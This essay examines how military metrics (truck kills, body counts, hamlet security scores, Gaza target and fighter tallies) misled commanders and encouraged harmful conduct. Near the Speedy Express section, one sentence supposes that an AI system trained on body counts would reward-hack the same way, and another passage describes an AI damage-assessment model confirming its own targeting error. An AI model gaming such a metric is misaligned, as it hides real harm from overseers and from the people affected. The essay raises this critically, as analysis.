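
Nalty gives reasons to doubt that imports show much about whether losses were high or low. North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, perhaps to replace those lost in the large campaign of the previous winter, but it was also preparing to invade the South. Four-fifths of the trucks ordered from the Soviet Union arrived at least six weeks before the invasion of March 1972, which is consistent with Hanoi preparing for future losses. North Vietnam's total imports of all goods almost tripled in 1971, and air attacks on the trail could not have destroyed enough to account for that increase.

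### From trucks to tons

Seventh Air Force analysts converted trucks and explosions into tons to estimate how much cargo the strikes had stopped. In the first campaign they counted 2.09 tons of supplies lost for each truck destroyed and 0.52 tons for each truck damaged. The next winter they counted one ton for a truck heading south and nothing for a truck heading north, which they assumed was empty. This improved on the earlier method, which credited aircraft with destroying cargo that the trucks had already delivered.

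They also gave each secondary explosion or fire a weight. This was 750 pounds until 24 March 1970, then 1,000 pounds, because new intelligence suggested that the supply dumps held more than analysts had thought. Crews reported 21,552 secondary explosions at dumps and truck parks during that campaign, which would represent about 8,080 tons of supplies at the lower value and about 10,780 at the higher. The revision may have been justified, but it could raise the tonnage by a third even if the bombing had exactly the same effect.

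Secondary explosions were weak evidence of a strike's effects anyway, since a strike could kill soldiers without causing one, and explosions could occur where no soldiers had died. In the winter of 1971–72, B-52s bombed suspected camps of soldiers walking south, and Task Force Alpha counted 15,192 secondary explosions, mostly through microphones near the targets. The unit called the project one of the most successful of the campaign. Slay, the Seventh Air Force's operations chief, suspected that the microphones were picking up American bombs with delayed fuses. A North Vietnamese soldier who survived one of the attacks later told interrogators that he had seen five bodies and five or six wounded men. He remembered no explosions afterwards except what seemed to be delayed-action bombs, and his group had carried nothing that would explode.

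The Seventh Air Force estimated that its attacks along the trail had killed 20,723 people during the first campaign. Analysts assumed that air attack had killed 5 percent of the 85,900 soldiers who entered southern Laos, or 4,295. For drivers, gunners and labourers, they multiplied the number of bombs dropped on each kind of target by the deaths that such a bomb would probably cause. Dropping twice as many bombs on the same kinds of target would double this second estimate, even if every additional bomb fell on empty forest. Nalty describes the result as "an exercise in metaphysics rather than mathematics", and the air force soon stopped making such estimates.

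Before the last dry-season campaign, planners checked the tonnage figures for the previous four wet- and dry-season campaigns. By their count, 135,360 tons had entered southern Laos. Aircraft had supposedly destroyed 99,494 tons, the enemy had used up 53,304 tons running and defending the trail, and 15,290 tons had come out at the other end. These add up to 168,088 tons, almost 33,000 more than went in. Unless the North Vietnamese had hidden that much along the trail beforehand, at least one of the figures was wrong.

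The planners decided that the estimate of supplies destroyed was the weakest and cut it by more than a third. They also warned that tonnage was "an index of effects rather than … an absolute value". They were reassured that the new total was close to one that Task Force Alpha had calculated differently, from the number of trucks its sensors counted entering and leaving each section of the trail. But to work out how much cargo remained in a section, Task Force Alpha first subtracted the trucks that crews had reported destroyed there. Any exaggeration by the crews would therefore distort both calculations, so the agreement between them was poor evidence that either was right.

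### How much got through

According to the first report on the 1970–71 campaign, the enemy brought 60,158 tons into Laos and either lost 88.3 percent of it to air attacks or had to use it up along the way. The other 11.7 percent, about 7,040 tons, would have been left for the battlefields. General William Momyer, who had commanded the Seventh Air Force earlier in the war and thought highly of the campaign, later concluded that about a quarter of the cargo, or some 15,000 tons, had reached enemy troops in South Vietnam. Stopping three-quarters of the cargo instead of almost nine-tenths still sounds like a success, but it would mean the enemy had more than twice as many supplies to fight with.

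Thomas Thayer, who spent three years running an office that analysed the war for the Pentagon, estimated that much more of the cargo reached the battlefield, over two-thirds of what started down the trail. He was describing the interdiction effort in general, but if the same share applied to this campaign, at least 40,000 tons would have arrived. Major General George Keegan, the Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief in 1968 and 1969, thought air power could impede no more than 10 to 15 percent of the enemy's supplies. So officials with good access to the evidence placed the share stopped anywhere from about a tenth to almost nine-tenths.

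These differences matter because the enemy needed little. In early 1969 the Seventh Air Force's analysts believed that communist forces in South Vietnam required 43 tons a day from the trail for normal activity. Spread over the 203 days of the 1970–71 campaign, the first report's figure comes to about 35 tons a day, which is below that requirement. Momyer's comes to 74, and Thayer's share comes to almost 200. The requirement may have changed by 1971, and an offensive would certainly have needed more. But on these numbers, the campaign left the enemy short only if the air force's first and most favourable estimate was roughly correct.

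The analysts could also explain away an unfavourable result. They calculated that fewer than 43 tons a day got through in January 1969 and took this as a sign of success. In February their figure rose to 66 tons, more than the enemy supposedly needed, and they concluded that much of it had refilled depleted stocks. That may have been true, but if any surplus can count as restocking, it is very hard to tell from the figures that a campaign has failed.

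### What a correct truck count would have told commanders

Even a perfect count of wrecks would not have shown whether the enemy was short of supplies. Before the 1969–70 campaign began, General David Jones, who had been vice commander of the Seventh Air Force, said, "We could have been 100 percent successful and killed zero trucks". If bombs and mines had closed the roads completely, no cargo would have arrived and there would have been no moving trucks to attack.

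Momyer argued that critics had misunderstood the aim. In a 1978 book that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, he wrote that the air force had never meant to stop all traffic, and had not done so in Europe or Korea either. It wanted to reduce supplies until the enemy could no longer sustain operations. That standard is fair, but applying it requires knowing what the enemy had in stock and how fast he was using it. Thayer thought that the air attacks probably did put a ceiling on the fighting in the South, "but it was pretty high". He estimated that only a twentieth of what North Vietnam imported started down the trail, so Hanoi had ample reserves to replace its losses.

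The CIA wanted to judge the campaign by what the enemy did in South Vietnam and dismissed the air force's calculations as a "numbers game". The agency argued that the bombing was at most an inconvenience if North Vietnamese units could still choose when to fight. This test came closer to measuring effectiveness than any count of trucks, but an army may also stay quiet for reasons unrelated to supplies.

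Momyer saw the lack of a major attack in the spring of 1971 as conclusive proof that the bombing had worked. A Pentagon review group was less certain. It thought shortages might have kept the North Vietnamese from attacking, but they might also have built up adequate stocks and decided to wait until more Americans had gone home. Either explanation would account for the quiet spring, and neither the truck count nor the level of fighting could show which was right. The invasion a year later showed that the North Vietnamese could accumulate enough for a large offensive while the bombing continued, but not why they had waited. To determine that, the Americans would have needed to know what was in the North Vietnamese depots and what North Vietnamese commanders were planning.

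### Targets struck in Iran

American forces publicly reported striking more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Reporting a strike is in one respect a more modest claim than reporting a truck kill, because it means only that a weapon reached its target. Guided weapons and better cameras also make it easier to check. But like the truck count, the total is a measure of performance, and it depends partly on how planners draw up their lists, because an air base can be one target or dozens of buildings and aircraft.

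American doctrine for battle damage assessment distinguishes between physical damage, functional damage, and the effect on the wider system that the target belongs to. If a bomb collapses the entrance to a tunnel where Iran keeps missile launchers, a satellite photograph can show the physical damage. The functional damage depends on whether the launchers inside still work and how long it will take to dig them out, and the effect on the wider system depends on how many missiles Iran can still fire in a day. The entrance may be destroyed while the launchers are untouched, and Iran may have enough other launchers to keep firing at the same rate.

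The American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 shows how far apart these judgements can be. Nobody seriously disputed that the bombs had hit the sites. But a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, suggested that the attack had set the nuclear programme back by only months. The director of the CIA soon said that rebuilding the key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon put the delay at one to two years. Analysts were assessing damage deep underground with little time to gather evidence, and they had to guess how quickly Iran would try to rebuild.

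Mobile missile launchers are more like the trucks in Laos, since they move, hide and can look like other vehicles. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. The air force's official survey of the war found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of them. Some of the vehicles they hit may have been launchers, but others were probably decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors have improved greatly since then, so the same error rate may not apply to Iran. The case still shows that a count of launchers hit needs separate evidence that the targets were launchers.

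AI can help assess physical damage. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, ran a competition for computer-vision models that compare satellite images from before and after a disaster and grade the damage to each building. Rescue teams used this kind of model to find badly hit areas after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey. Armed forces could use it too, because a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day produces more images than analysts can study closely. However, the public evidence is better for disasters than for war, and the reported total for Iran does not show how many strikes a model assessed.

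Such a model grades only visible damage, not whether the target still works. If the same software also nominates targets, its damage assessments can repeat its targeting errors. Suppose a model mistakes a water tanker for a missile launcher, and an aircraft destroys it. The model may then compare images from before and after the strike and report, with high confidence, that a launcher was destroyed. The report repeats the original mistake but looks like confirmation, much as Task Force Alpha's tonnage repeated the crews' claims. To find the error, an analyst would need independent evidence, such as an intercepted message or a close look at the wreck.

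## What happens when people are rewarded for the count

Some errors in the truck count were unavoidable, because a crew flying at night could not always tell a burning truck from a burning fuel drum. The body count was often no more reliable, even though infantrymen could walk up to the dead and count them. Commanders wanted high numbers, and their subordinates could supply them by guessing at bodies nobody had seen, reporting the same body twice, or listing dead civilians as enemy soldiers. Some also raised the count by killing people without finding out who they were, so the pressure for high numbers affected who was killed as well as what was reported.

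### From estimate to target

Westmoreland's staff needed the number of enemy dead to estimate attrition. The count became a target once superiors used it to compare units and their officers. A battalion commander often held his post for only about six months, and his promotion depended on what his superior wrote about him. He could hardly show in that time that villages had become safer, but he could report enemy dead every week. Some units posted running tallies, and some rewarded kills with extra leave or beer. Veterans also describe quotas, but these were mostly local and spoken, so it is hard to establish how common they were.

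Williams, in *We don't do body counts*, describes officers in Saigon also giving reporters precise tallies every day, because they could use the number to show Congress and the public that the war was progressing.

The rules for counting left plenty of room for error. The American command told units to include men of fighting age and anyone else known to have carried arms, so a dead man could be counted even if he had no weapon. Philip Caputo, a marine lieutenant in 1965 and 1966, remembered a simpler rule: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." In free-fire zones, soldiers could treat anyone they found as an enemy because civilians were assumed to have left, but many had stayed or had come back to work their fields.

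### Operation Speedy Express

Operation Speedy Express ran from December 1968 through May 1969 in the northern Mekong Delta, a region of rice paddies, canals and crowded villages. Peace talks were beginning in Paris, and American officials wanted to bring as much of the delta as possible under Saigon's control. Type Investigations (2008) calls this a "land rush". The 9th Infantry Division, which Major General Julian Ewell commanded until April, did most of the fighting, with support from helicopter gunships and B-52s. It reported 10,899 enemy dead and 267 American dead, and it captured 748 weapons.

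The division's kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American killed, rose steeply. A history excerpted on the e-book site Bookmate gives it as 24 to 1 in the first month, 68 to 1 in March and 134 to 1 in April. In the first quarter of 1969, the ratio was double the next highest among American divisions. By April, the division accounted for a third of the enemy dead from the eight divisions the Pentagon was tracking.

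A kill ratio can rise because soldiers are fighting better or because they are shooting people who can't shoot back. Suppose a company fights an armed platoon, killing 20 men and losing two of its own, for a ratio of 10 to 1. If it then kills 20 unarmed farmers and reports them as Viet Cong, it has 40 reported kills for the same two losses, and the ratio doubles to 20 to 1. Killing the farmers didn't weaken the enemy, but a superior who grades the company on its kill ratio will think it has improved.

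Captured weapons provided a rough check, since killing an unarmed farmer added to the body count but left no rifle to collect. The division captured one weapon for every 14.6 people it reported killed. Part of this gap has innocent explanations, though they applied to other divisions too. Rifles sank in canals, survivors carried them off, and helicopter crews that killed from the air seldom landed to search for guns. Colonel David Hackworth, who commanded one of the 9th's battalions and became one of Ewell's fiercest critics, said the division had the lowest ratio of captured weapons to reported dead in Vietnam.

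The argument has never been settled. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, a page on a Defense Department website, notes that journalists and others questioned the figures. Ewell's chief of staff, Colonel Ira Hunt, later wrote about the operation in a book, and reviewers disagree about whether he explains the missing weapons. HistoryNet's *Praising ‘Unparalled’ Pioneers of Tactical Innovation* credits him with addressing the problem directly, while SpeedReaders' *The 9th Infantry Division in Vietnam* finds no answer in the book.

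In 1972 the army's own inspector general concluded that there was "a fairly solid case" for several thousand civilian casualties, and estimated 5,000 to 7,000. The table shows what would remain of the division's results if all of those people died and the division counted every one of them as an enemy soldier.

| Version of the Speedy Express figures | Enemy dead | Enemy dead per American killed | Enemy dead per weapon captured |
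|---|---|---|---|
| As the division reported them | 10,899 | 41 | 14.6 |
| Less 5,000 civilians | 5,899 | 22 | 7.9 |
| Less 7,000 civilians | 3,899 | 15 | 5.2 |

Both assumptions are probably too strong. "Casualties" can include the wounded, and some dead civilians never entered the count. So the table shows how large the error could be, but doesn't give a corrected result. At the upper end of the range, nearly two-thirds of the people the division reported as enemy dead could have been civilians.

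In 1970 an anonymous soldier who signed himself "Concerned Sergeant" wrote to Westmoreland, by then the army's chief of staff. He alleged killings equivalent to "a My Lai each month for over a year", referring to the village where American soldiers had murdered several hundred people in March 1968, and blamed the division's pressure for bodies. No court tested his claims, but he described the same cause as Hackworth, a competition to produce the highest count.

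### The division's own account

In *Sharpening the Combat Edge*, Ewell and Hunt (1974) presented their work as analysis rather than a drive for a higher body count, describing a "systematic blending of military judgment, data collection, and simple problem solving techniques". Ewell had learned some operations research, the use of mathematics to solve military problems, in an earlier post, and Hunt had worked on management planning at the Pentagon. Two years after the inspector general's estimate, the army published their book in a series by senior officers meant to help it prepare for future wars.

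Much of the book covers ordinary good management, such as how best to use soldiers, helicopters and intelligence. Its chapter on the limitations of analysis is four pages long. Ewell and Hunt write that their approach "seemed to help produce sizable increases in both overall performance and efficiency", but they also admit that in many cases they could not determine exactly which factors had made the operations go so well.

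That admission is fair, but it leaves out the possibility that some of the results were not what they seemed. An analyst who picks tactics by their results can choose only as well as those results are measured. Suppose that in one week a foot patrol kills four armed guerrillas, while a helicopter crew firing at people who are out after curfew kills twelve, of whom three are guerrillas. By the body count, the helicopter is three times as effective, even though the patrol killed more guerrillas and the helicopter crew killed nine civilians. If the division studies its records and moves resources from patrols to helicopters, its analysis will make things worse while the count improves. An AI system trained on the same count could go wrong in the same way, which is a case of reward hacking.

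In April 1969, the month of the 134-to-1 ratio, Ewell left the division to command II Field Force, a much larger American formation around Saigon, and he rose to lieutenant general. One promotion doesn't prove that the army promoted men for body counts, but other officers could see that the commander with the highest count had advanced.

### What the officers said

In April 1970 Westmoreland asked for a review of the army's moral and professional climate. A US Army War College team completed the *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) in ten weeks. The study used questionnaires from 415 officers, about 250 of whom also joined group discussions. Most were students or teachers at army schools, and many had been picked for senior command. The team wanted experienced judgement and did not claim that the sample represented the whole officer corps.

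When the officers described in their own words how the army fell short of its ideals, they complained most often about distorted reporting, which came up in 189 of the 415 responses, or 46 percent. Their most common example was the report on an officer's own performance. The body count was one of several others, along with figures for soldiers absent without leave, so the 46 percent is not the share of officers who had seen false body counts. The officers described the same habit in very different kinds of report, which suggests that the difficulty of counting the dead in a jungle was not the cause.

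The officers' explanations were mostly about rewards. Unrealistic goals or quotas came up in 126 responses and pressure for statistics in 84. One major wrote that an honest commander "gets into trouble while the dishonest commander gets promoted". The US Army War College team concluded that the army was rewarding short-term results that were easy to measure, and that telling officers to be honest would not be enough. It recommended removing statistical competition between units wherever possible and replacing numerical inspection scores with a pass or a fail. Many of the officers objected to the misuse of statistics, but neither they nor the team wanted to abolish them.

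In 1974 Douglas Kinnard sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Kinnard was a retired brigadier general who had headed operations analysis at Westmoreland's headquarters and later became a political scientist. About 111 of the generals (64 percent) replied. According to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, 61 percent of them said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 percent considered the kill ratio a misleading guide to progress. One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army".

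If every general who didn't reply had disagreed, the share would fall from 61 percent to 39 percent of those Kinnard contacted. That would still be remarkable, because many of these men had passed the counts upward and had reason to defend them. But they answered after American troops had left, when it was easier to find fault. The answer "often inflated" also doesn't show how much the counts were exaggerated, or whether the extra dead were invented or were civilians.

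### The case for the totals

The counts may have been less wrong in total than the generals' answers imply. The Defense Department put the number of communist forces killed between 1965 and 1974 at about 950,000. In 1995 Hanoi announced that 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975. In 1969 the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci told General Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's defence minister, that the Americans said he had lost half a million men, and Giap replied that the number was exact. Westmoreland also maintained that captured documents supported the count.

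Before Hanoi released its figure, the political scientist Guenter Lewy had estimated a much lower total. He cut the body count by 30 percent, because defence officials thought it was inflated by that much. He then assumed that a third of the remaining dead were civilians, which left about 444,000. Hanoi's figure suggests that his estimate was too low, but the two are not strictly comparable. Hanoi's covers a longer period and probably includes many men who died of disease, or of wounds after a battle, whom American units could not have counted.

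Those uncounted deaths may also explain how the total could be about right when so many reports were wrong. Suppose units report 100 enemy dead, of whom 60 were fighters and 40 were civilians. Another 40 fighters die under bombs in the forest or in field hospitals, where no American sees them. The true number of dead fighters is then 100, which matches the reports even though 40 of the people they counted were civilians. So even when national totals agree, a particular division may still have counted civilians as enemy dead. Captured documents are also limited, because they are most useful for battles against regular units that kept records, and much less useful for a man shot in a field at night.

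### A model of choosing what to measure

*Performance measurement in military operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2015) uses a principal-agent model to explain why a government would judge its army by a figure so easy to abuse. Economists use this model when one party (the principal) depends on another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully observe. Here the principal is a government or high command, and the agent is the military organization doing the fighting.

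In the model, the principal has to choose among imperfect metrics while unsure what sort of agent it has and what sort of war it is in. Its choice affects what the agent does, because the agent wants to be judged well, and determines what the principal learns. A metric can be good for influencing the agent but bad for informing the principal, or the reverse. Blanken and Lepore show that both kinds of uncertainty can lead the principal to choose a metric that makes the agent behave destructively. The principal may then become too optimistic and continue the war longer.

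A government that is unsure what its commanders are like has a sensible reason to choose the body count. If it suspects that they are timid, it will want a measure that gets them out of camp, and a unit that stays in camp reports no bodies. But the same measure makes an already aggressive commander more aggressive.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a government is unsure which of two wars it is fighting and thinks them equally likely. In the mountain war, the enemy is a regular army far from any village, and a month of hard fighting kills 100 enemy soldiers. In the village war, the enemy lives among civilians, and the same month of fighting kills 40 fighters and 60 civilians. One angry relative of each dead civilian then joins the enemy, so the enemy ends the month with 20 more fighters than it had at the start.

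The commander reports 100 enemy dead a month in either case, so the government cannot tell from the reports which war it is fighting. It still considers the two equally likely and expects the enemy to shrink by an average of 40 men a month (half of 100 lost, less half of 20 gained), so it has reason to continue. If it is fighting the village war, after a year it will have read reports of 1,200 enemy dead while the enemy has gained 240 men.

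Suppose the government instead asks whether its officials can safely sleep in the villages, and the answer correctly identifies which war it is fighting nine times out of ten. If the answer is no, the chance that it is in the village war rises from 50 to 90 percent. The enemy can now be expected to gain 8 men a month (90 percent of 20 gained, less 10 percent of 100 lost), so the government has reason to stop or to fight differently. The commander would also have reason to protect villages instead of hunting for bodies. He might cheat on this measure too, perhaps by sending officials only to the safest villages, but a false report would be easier to expose because the officials could say where they had slept.

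The example assumes that the government wants to know how the war is going. Larsen, in a thesis on performance measurement in war, argues that political leaders and military commands used such measurements as a substitute for victory. Politicians used them to show the public that a war was succeeding, and commands used them partly to keep politicians from interfering. If that is right, leaders and commands would not always have chosen better metrics even with better information, because they benefited from good news.

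American commanders eventually grew wary of the count. In 2002, when reporters in Afghanistan asked General Tommy Franks about casualties, he replied, "We don't do body counts." Dropping the count did not end the pressure to report success. In *Lying to Ourselves, Part One*, a 2015 Army War College monograph, Wong and Gerras report that the Army still imposed more requirements than its units could meet, and that officers reported meeting them anyway.

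### Pressure for targets in Gaza

In the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel used AI to help produce targets in Gaza much faster than before. In an interview earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in one day.

The evidence that staff were under pressure to produce more targets is weaker than the evidence that they produced them faster, because it comes from anonymous sources, whereas Kochavi gave his figures on the record. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in 2023 and 2024 that, according to intelligence officers, superiors kept demanding more targets and staff felt judged by how many they produced. The military said that its systems were tools for analysts, who had to check each target independently. Neither Kochavi's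 figures nor the officers' accounts establish that anyone set a numerical quota.

This pressure would act earlier than it did in Vietnam, where it mostly concerned the number of dead after a fight. Suppose analysts can find 50 targets a week with strong evidence, and 90 percent of these are correct. Their superiors want 100, so the analysts accept weaker evidence for the other 50, and only 60 percent of those are correct. Output doubles, but wrong targets rise from 5 to 25. With a system such as Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, staff could produce more names by lowering the score that qualified someone as a target.

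### Claims of fighters killed in Gaza

The number of fighters killed is better documented. Israeli officials gave changing totals throughout the war. The military claimed 13,000 in February 2024 and 12,000 a week later, then 17,000 in August and 14,000 in October. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said "close to 20,000" in November, and the outgoing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, repeated 20,000 in January 2025. A cumulative death toll can't fall, so some of these figures must have been wrong or used different definitions.

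In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, compared such claims with a classified database kept by Israeli military intelligence. It reported that in May 2025 the database listed 47,653 people whom the military considered active fighters in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. The two groups total 8,900, less than half of what Netanyahu and Halevi had claimed months earlier.

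The investigators compared the 8,900 named fighters listed as dead with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had recorded by then. The named fighters made up about 17 percent, and the investigators counted the other 83 percent as civilians. But as +972 Magazine acknowledges, the database leaves out fighters whom Israel could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. If 4,000 of the dead were such fighters, the civilian share would be about 76 percent. The ministry's total may also be too low, which could push the share back up. The public claim of 20,000 dead fighters would be right only if the database had missed more than 11,000, which is more than it lists as dead.

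Unnamed intelligence sources said that some of the higher claims probably came from an older database at Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, which held an estimate of about 17,000 dead but no list of names. Commanders in the field had supplied many of the numbers, as they had in the Mekong Delta. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," one source said. An official security source, also unnamed, confirmed that early figures had relied largely on officers' testimony and said that the counting method had since changed.

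Three sources also described a "war dashboard", a daily graph of fighters killed that Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200, shared with his subordinates as a measure of success. Sariel declined to comment. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said on the record that in this system "the more you killed, the more you succeeded", and that people lied about the numbers as a result. This was his judgement of the military's culture, and he did not claim to have audited the database.

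The military confirmed that the database existed. When it first responded to the investigation, at the end of July, it did not dispute the figures and called the count a complex intelligence process. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the military said the figures were incorrect and did not match its systems. It gave no corrected number and did not immediately explain why its answer had changed. DW's *Israeli data shows civilians make up at least 83% of Gaza dead* (2025) reports the same investigation, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

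The database is still a better kind of record than the body count was. It is said to hold a specific piece of intelligence for each person it lists as certainly dead, so another analyst could check the entry. Using the database also makes a large difference to any judgement of attrition. American intelligence estimates suggest that Hamas recruited about 15,000 fighters during the war. The armed groups would have been past the crossover point and shrinking if Israel had killed 20,000 fighters, but growing if it had killed 8,900.

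## How scores set by formula directed force

The United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to track whether life in the villages was becoming safer, which the body count could not show. The system turned regular questionnaires into a security score for almost every hamlet in South Vietnam. Several of these small settlements made up a village. The surviving files, listed in the National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), contain monthly records from January 1967 to January 1974.

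The questions were about the population's security, so the score came closer to measuring effectiveness than any count of bodies or trucks did. But military planners also used the score to help decide where to bomb, and the bombing made the hamlets less secure.

### From a questionnaire to a letter

In the first version, American officers who advised South Vietnamese district governments rated every hamlet in their district each month, from A for the most secure to E for the least. They had written criteria but relied heavily on their own judgement. In a revised version, which began in July 1969, advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, visited hamlets and talked to residents to get the answers, and a computer then calculated each hamlet's grade.

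*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, by the economists Dell and Querubin (2017), reconstructs the calculation from wartime documents. Most of the questions fell into 19 groups. For each group, the computer used Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities using new evidence, to estimate how likely the hamlet was to be an A, a B and so on. This required a table showing how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each class.

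Suppose a group has only two questions: whether armed Viet Cong entered the hamlet this month, and whether the hamlet chief sleeps at home. The adviser answers no to the first and yes to the second. The computer starts by treating all five classes as equally likely. For each class, it multiplies the probabilities of the two answers, then scales the products so that they add up to 100 percent. This example follows the real steps but uses invented questions and probabilities.

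| Class | Points | Chance of "no" to the first question | Chance of "yes" to the second | Product | Probability of the class (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 63.2% |
| B | 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 24.6% |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 8.8% |
| D | 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.6% |
| E | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9% |

The computer then averages the points, weighting each class by its probability. The result is 4.46, which it rounds to 4, a B. If the table had given a chief in an A hamlet a 0.9 chance of sleeping at home instead of 0.8, the average would have been just over 4.50, and the same hamlet, under the same conditions, would have been rated an A.

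The actual probabilities were based on field officers' guesses. Staff sent the officers a survey that began, "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The answers varied widely, so the staff threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Multiplying the probabilities also treats each answer used in a score as independent evidence, though the answers are often related. For example, if a chief sleeps at home because the Viet Cong have stopped coming, the formula counts the same fact twice.

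The computer combined the rounded scores two or three at a time to reach a single grade. When it combined two, it averaged them and rounded down. A hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.49 had them rounded to 5 and 4, which average 4.5, so it got a 4, or a B. A hamlet with two scores of 4.5 had both rounded to 5 and got an A, although its average before rounding was lower. The computer gave planners only the final letter for each hamlet, not the decimals.

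### Testing the advisers' ratings

The army commissioned a test of the first version while it was still new. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues visited forty district advisory teams and sent Saigon University students to interview people in the hamlets. They compared the advisers' ratings with those of residents, hamlet chiefs and the study's own analysts.

This tested whether different observers agreed, and Pool and colleagues said that it could not establish whether the ratings were true. There was no independent standard of pacification to check them against.

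Pool and colleagues judged the system basically sound at every level from the whole country down to the district, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They had less confidence in the ratings of economic and social development. Some individual ratings looked questionable as a guide to a single hamlet. Advisers who knew Vietnamese tended to give more reliable ratings, as did teams that included a civilian.

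This should have been a warning against using the ratings to choose hamlets for attack. Errors in individual hamlets' ratings can cancel out in a district average, but a planner who picks one hamlet is relying on a single rating and whatever error it contains. Pool and colleagues nevertheless suggested that advisers could use the reports to identify priority areas for military operations. By then American and South Vietnamese forces were moving toward that practice. The Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which began later in 1968, aimed to drive the Viet Cong out of hamlets graded D or E.

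Critics also charged that advisers were grading their own work. An adviser's job was to help make his district safer, so a rising score reflected well on him. David Donovan, a former adviser, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked officers filled in the forms hastily or left them to subordinates, and raised the scores over time to fake progress.

The evidence for widespread inflation is weak. Pool and colleagues looked for an upward drift in ratings over each adviser's tour and found none. They still saw the danger, since they recommended that superiors judge advisers by their candour and accuracy instead of by progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that Donovan's experience was typical and point out that scores tended to fall in the years they studied. Scores could still have been inflated, because honest answers might have lowered them further. But the revised version was harder to manipulate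 because advisers did not know the probabilities in the formula and couldn't tell whether a rosier answer would change the letter score.

The answers also seem to have contained real information. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, a later analysis of the same records, reports that killings of civilians varied with how much control each side had over the territory, as theories of civil war predict. That pattern would be surprising if advisers had mostly made up their answers.

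### A natural experiment in bombing

The effect of bombing on a village is usually very hard to measure, because a simple comparison can't separate cause from effect. If heavily bombed hamlets had more guerrillas than others, the bombs may have driven people to join the guerrillas, or the air force may have bombed those hamlets because the guerrillas were already there.

The rounding helped Dell and Querubin avoid this problem. Hamlets with scores of 4.49 and 4.51 were almost equally secure, but planners saw a B for the first and an A for the second. Most air strikes in South Vietnam were planned in advance, and more than half did not respond to fresh intelligence. In allocating them, planners considered the hamlet's grade along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the regional command's aims. If the lower grade led to more bombing, researchers could compare the two hamlets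 afterwards, much as they would compare the two groups in a randomized trial.

The unrounded scores had never been printed, so Dell and Querubin had to recreate them. They found the tables of probabilities in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair, an army base in Washington, and the advisers' answers on computer tapes in the National Archives. They could then measure how far each hamlet's scores were from the nearest threshold at which its overall grade would have changed. Their main sample had about 12,200 hamlets, each included only once, when it first came close to a threshold.

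In the quarter after the computer graded the hamlets, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The sample average was 28 percent. The chance of a strike in a given month rose from about 5 percent for the weakest As to 10 percent for the strongest Bs, and from about 55 to nearly 75 percent across the threshold between D and E. There was no visible jump between C and D.

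Several checks support the comparison. Before the grades came out, hamlets on both sides of a threshold had received about the same number of strikes and were alike in nearly every other respect the researchers could measure. In 1969, when the computer calculated grades in a trial but nobody distributed them, falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. The grades also didn't affect where ground troops, naval forces, local militias or development teams went in the following quarter, so the air strikes most likely caused any later difference between the hamlets.

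### What the bombing did

The bombed hamlets became less secure. The table gives Dell and Querubin's estimates of the effect of an average amount of bombing up to the American withdrawal, compared with no bombing.

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
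| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

The guerrilla squad matters most here because its members were part-time fighters from the village itself. Full-time Viet Cong units might have moved in from elsewhere, but more village squads suggest that more local people were fighting. Dell and Querubin also looked for effects on neighbouring hamlets. They found little effect, mostly in the same direction as in the bombed hamlets, so there is no sign that bombing one hamlet frightened the next into abandoning the Viet Cong.

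Strikes in one quarter made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further strikes more likely. A planner who looked only at the scores would have seen a hamlet that kept getting worse and seemed to need more bombing, and he could not have told that the bombing was part of the cause.

Dell and Querubin can say less about why this happened. Interviews and memoirs suggest that people who had lost relatives or homes blamed the Americans and the Saigon government. American leaflets told villagers that they could prevent further attacks, and one that Dell and Querubin reproduce advised them to "ask the Viet Cong to leave the village". Few unarmed farmers could make armed men leave, so villagers had little choice and a reason to be angry at the threat. Economic damage may also have left people with less to lose by joining the guerrillas, but its effects appeared later and were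 weaker.

### How far the result reaches

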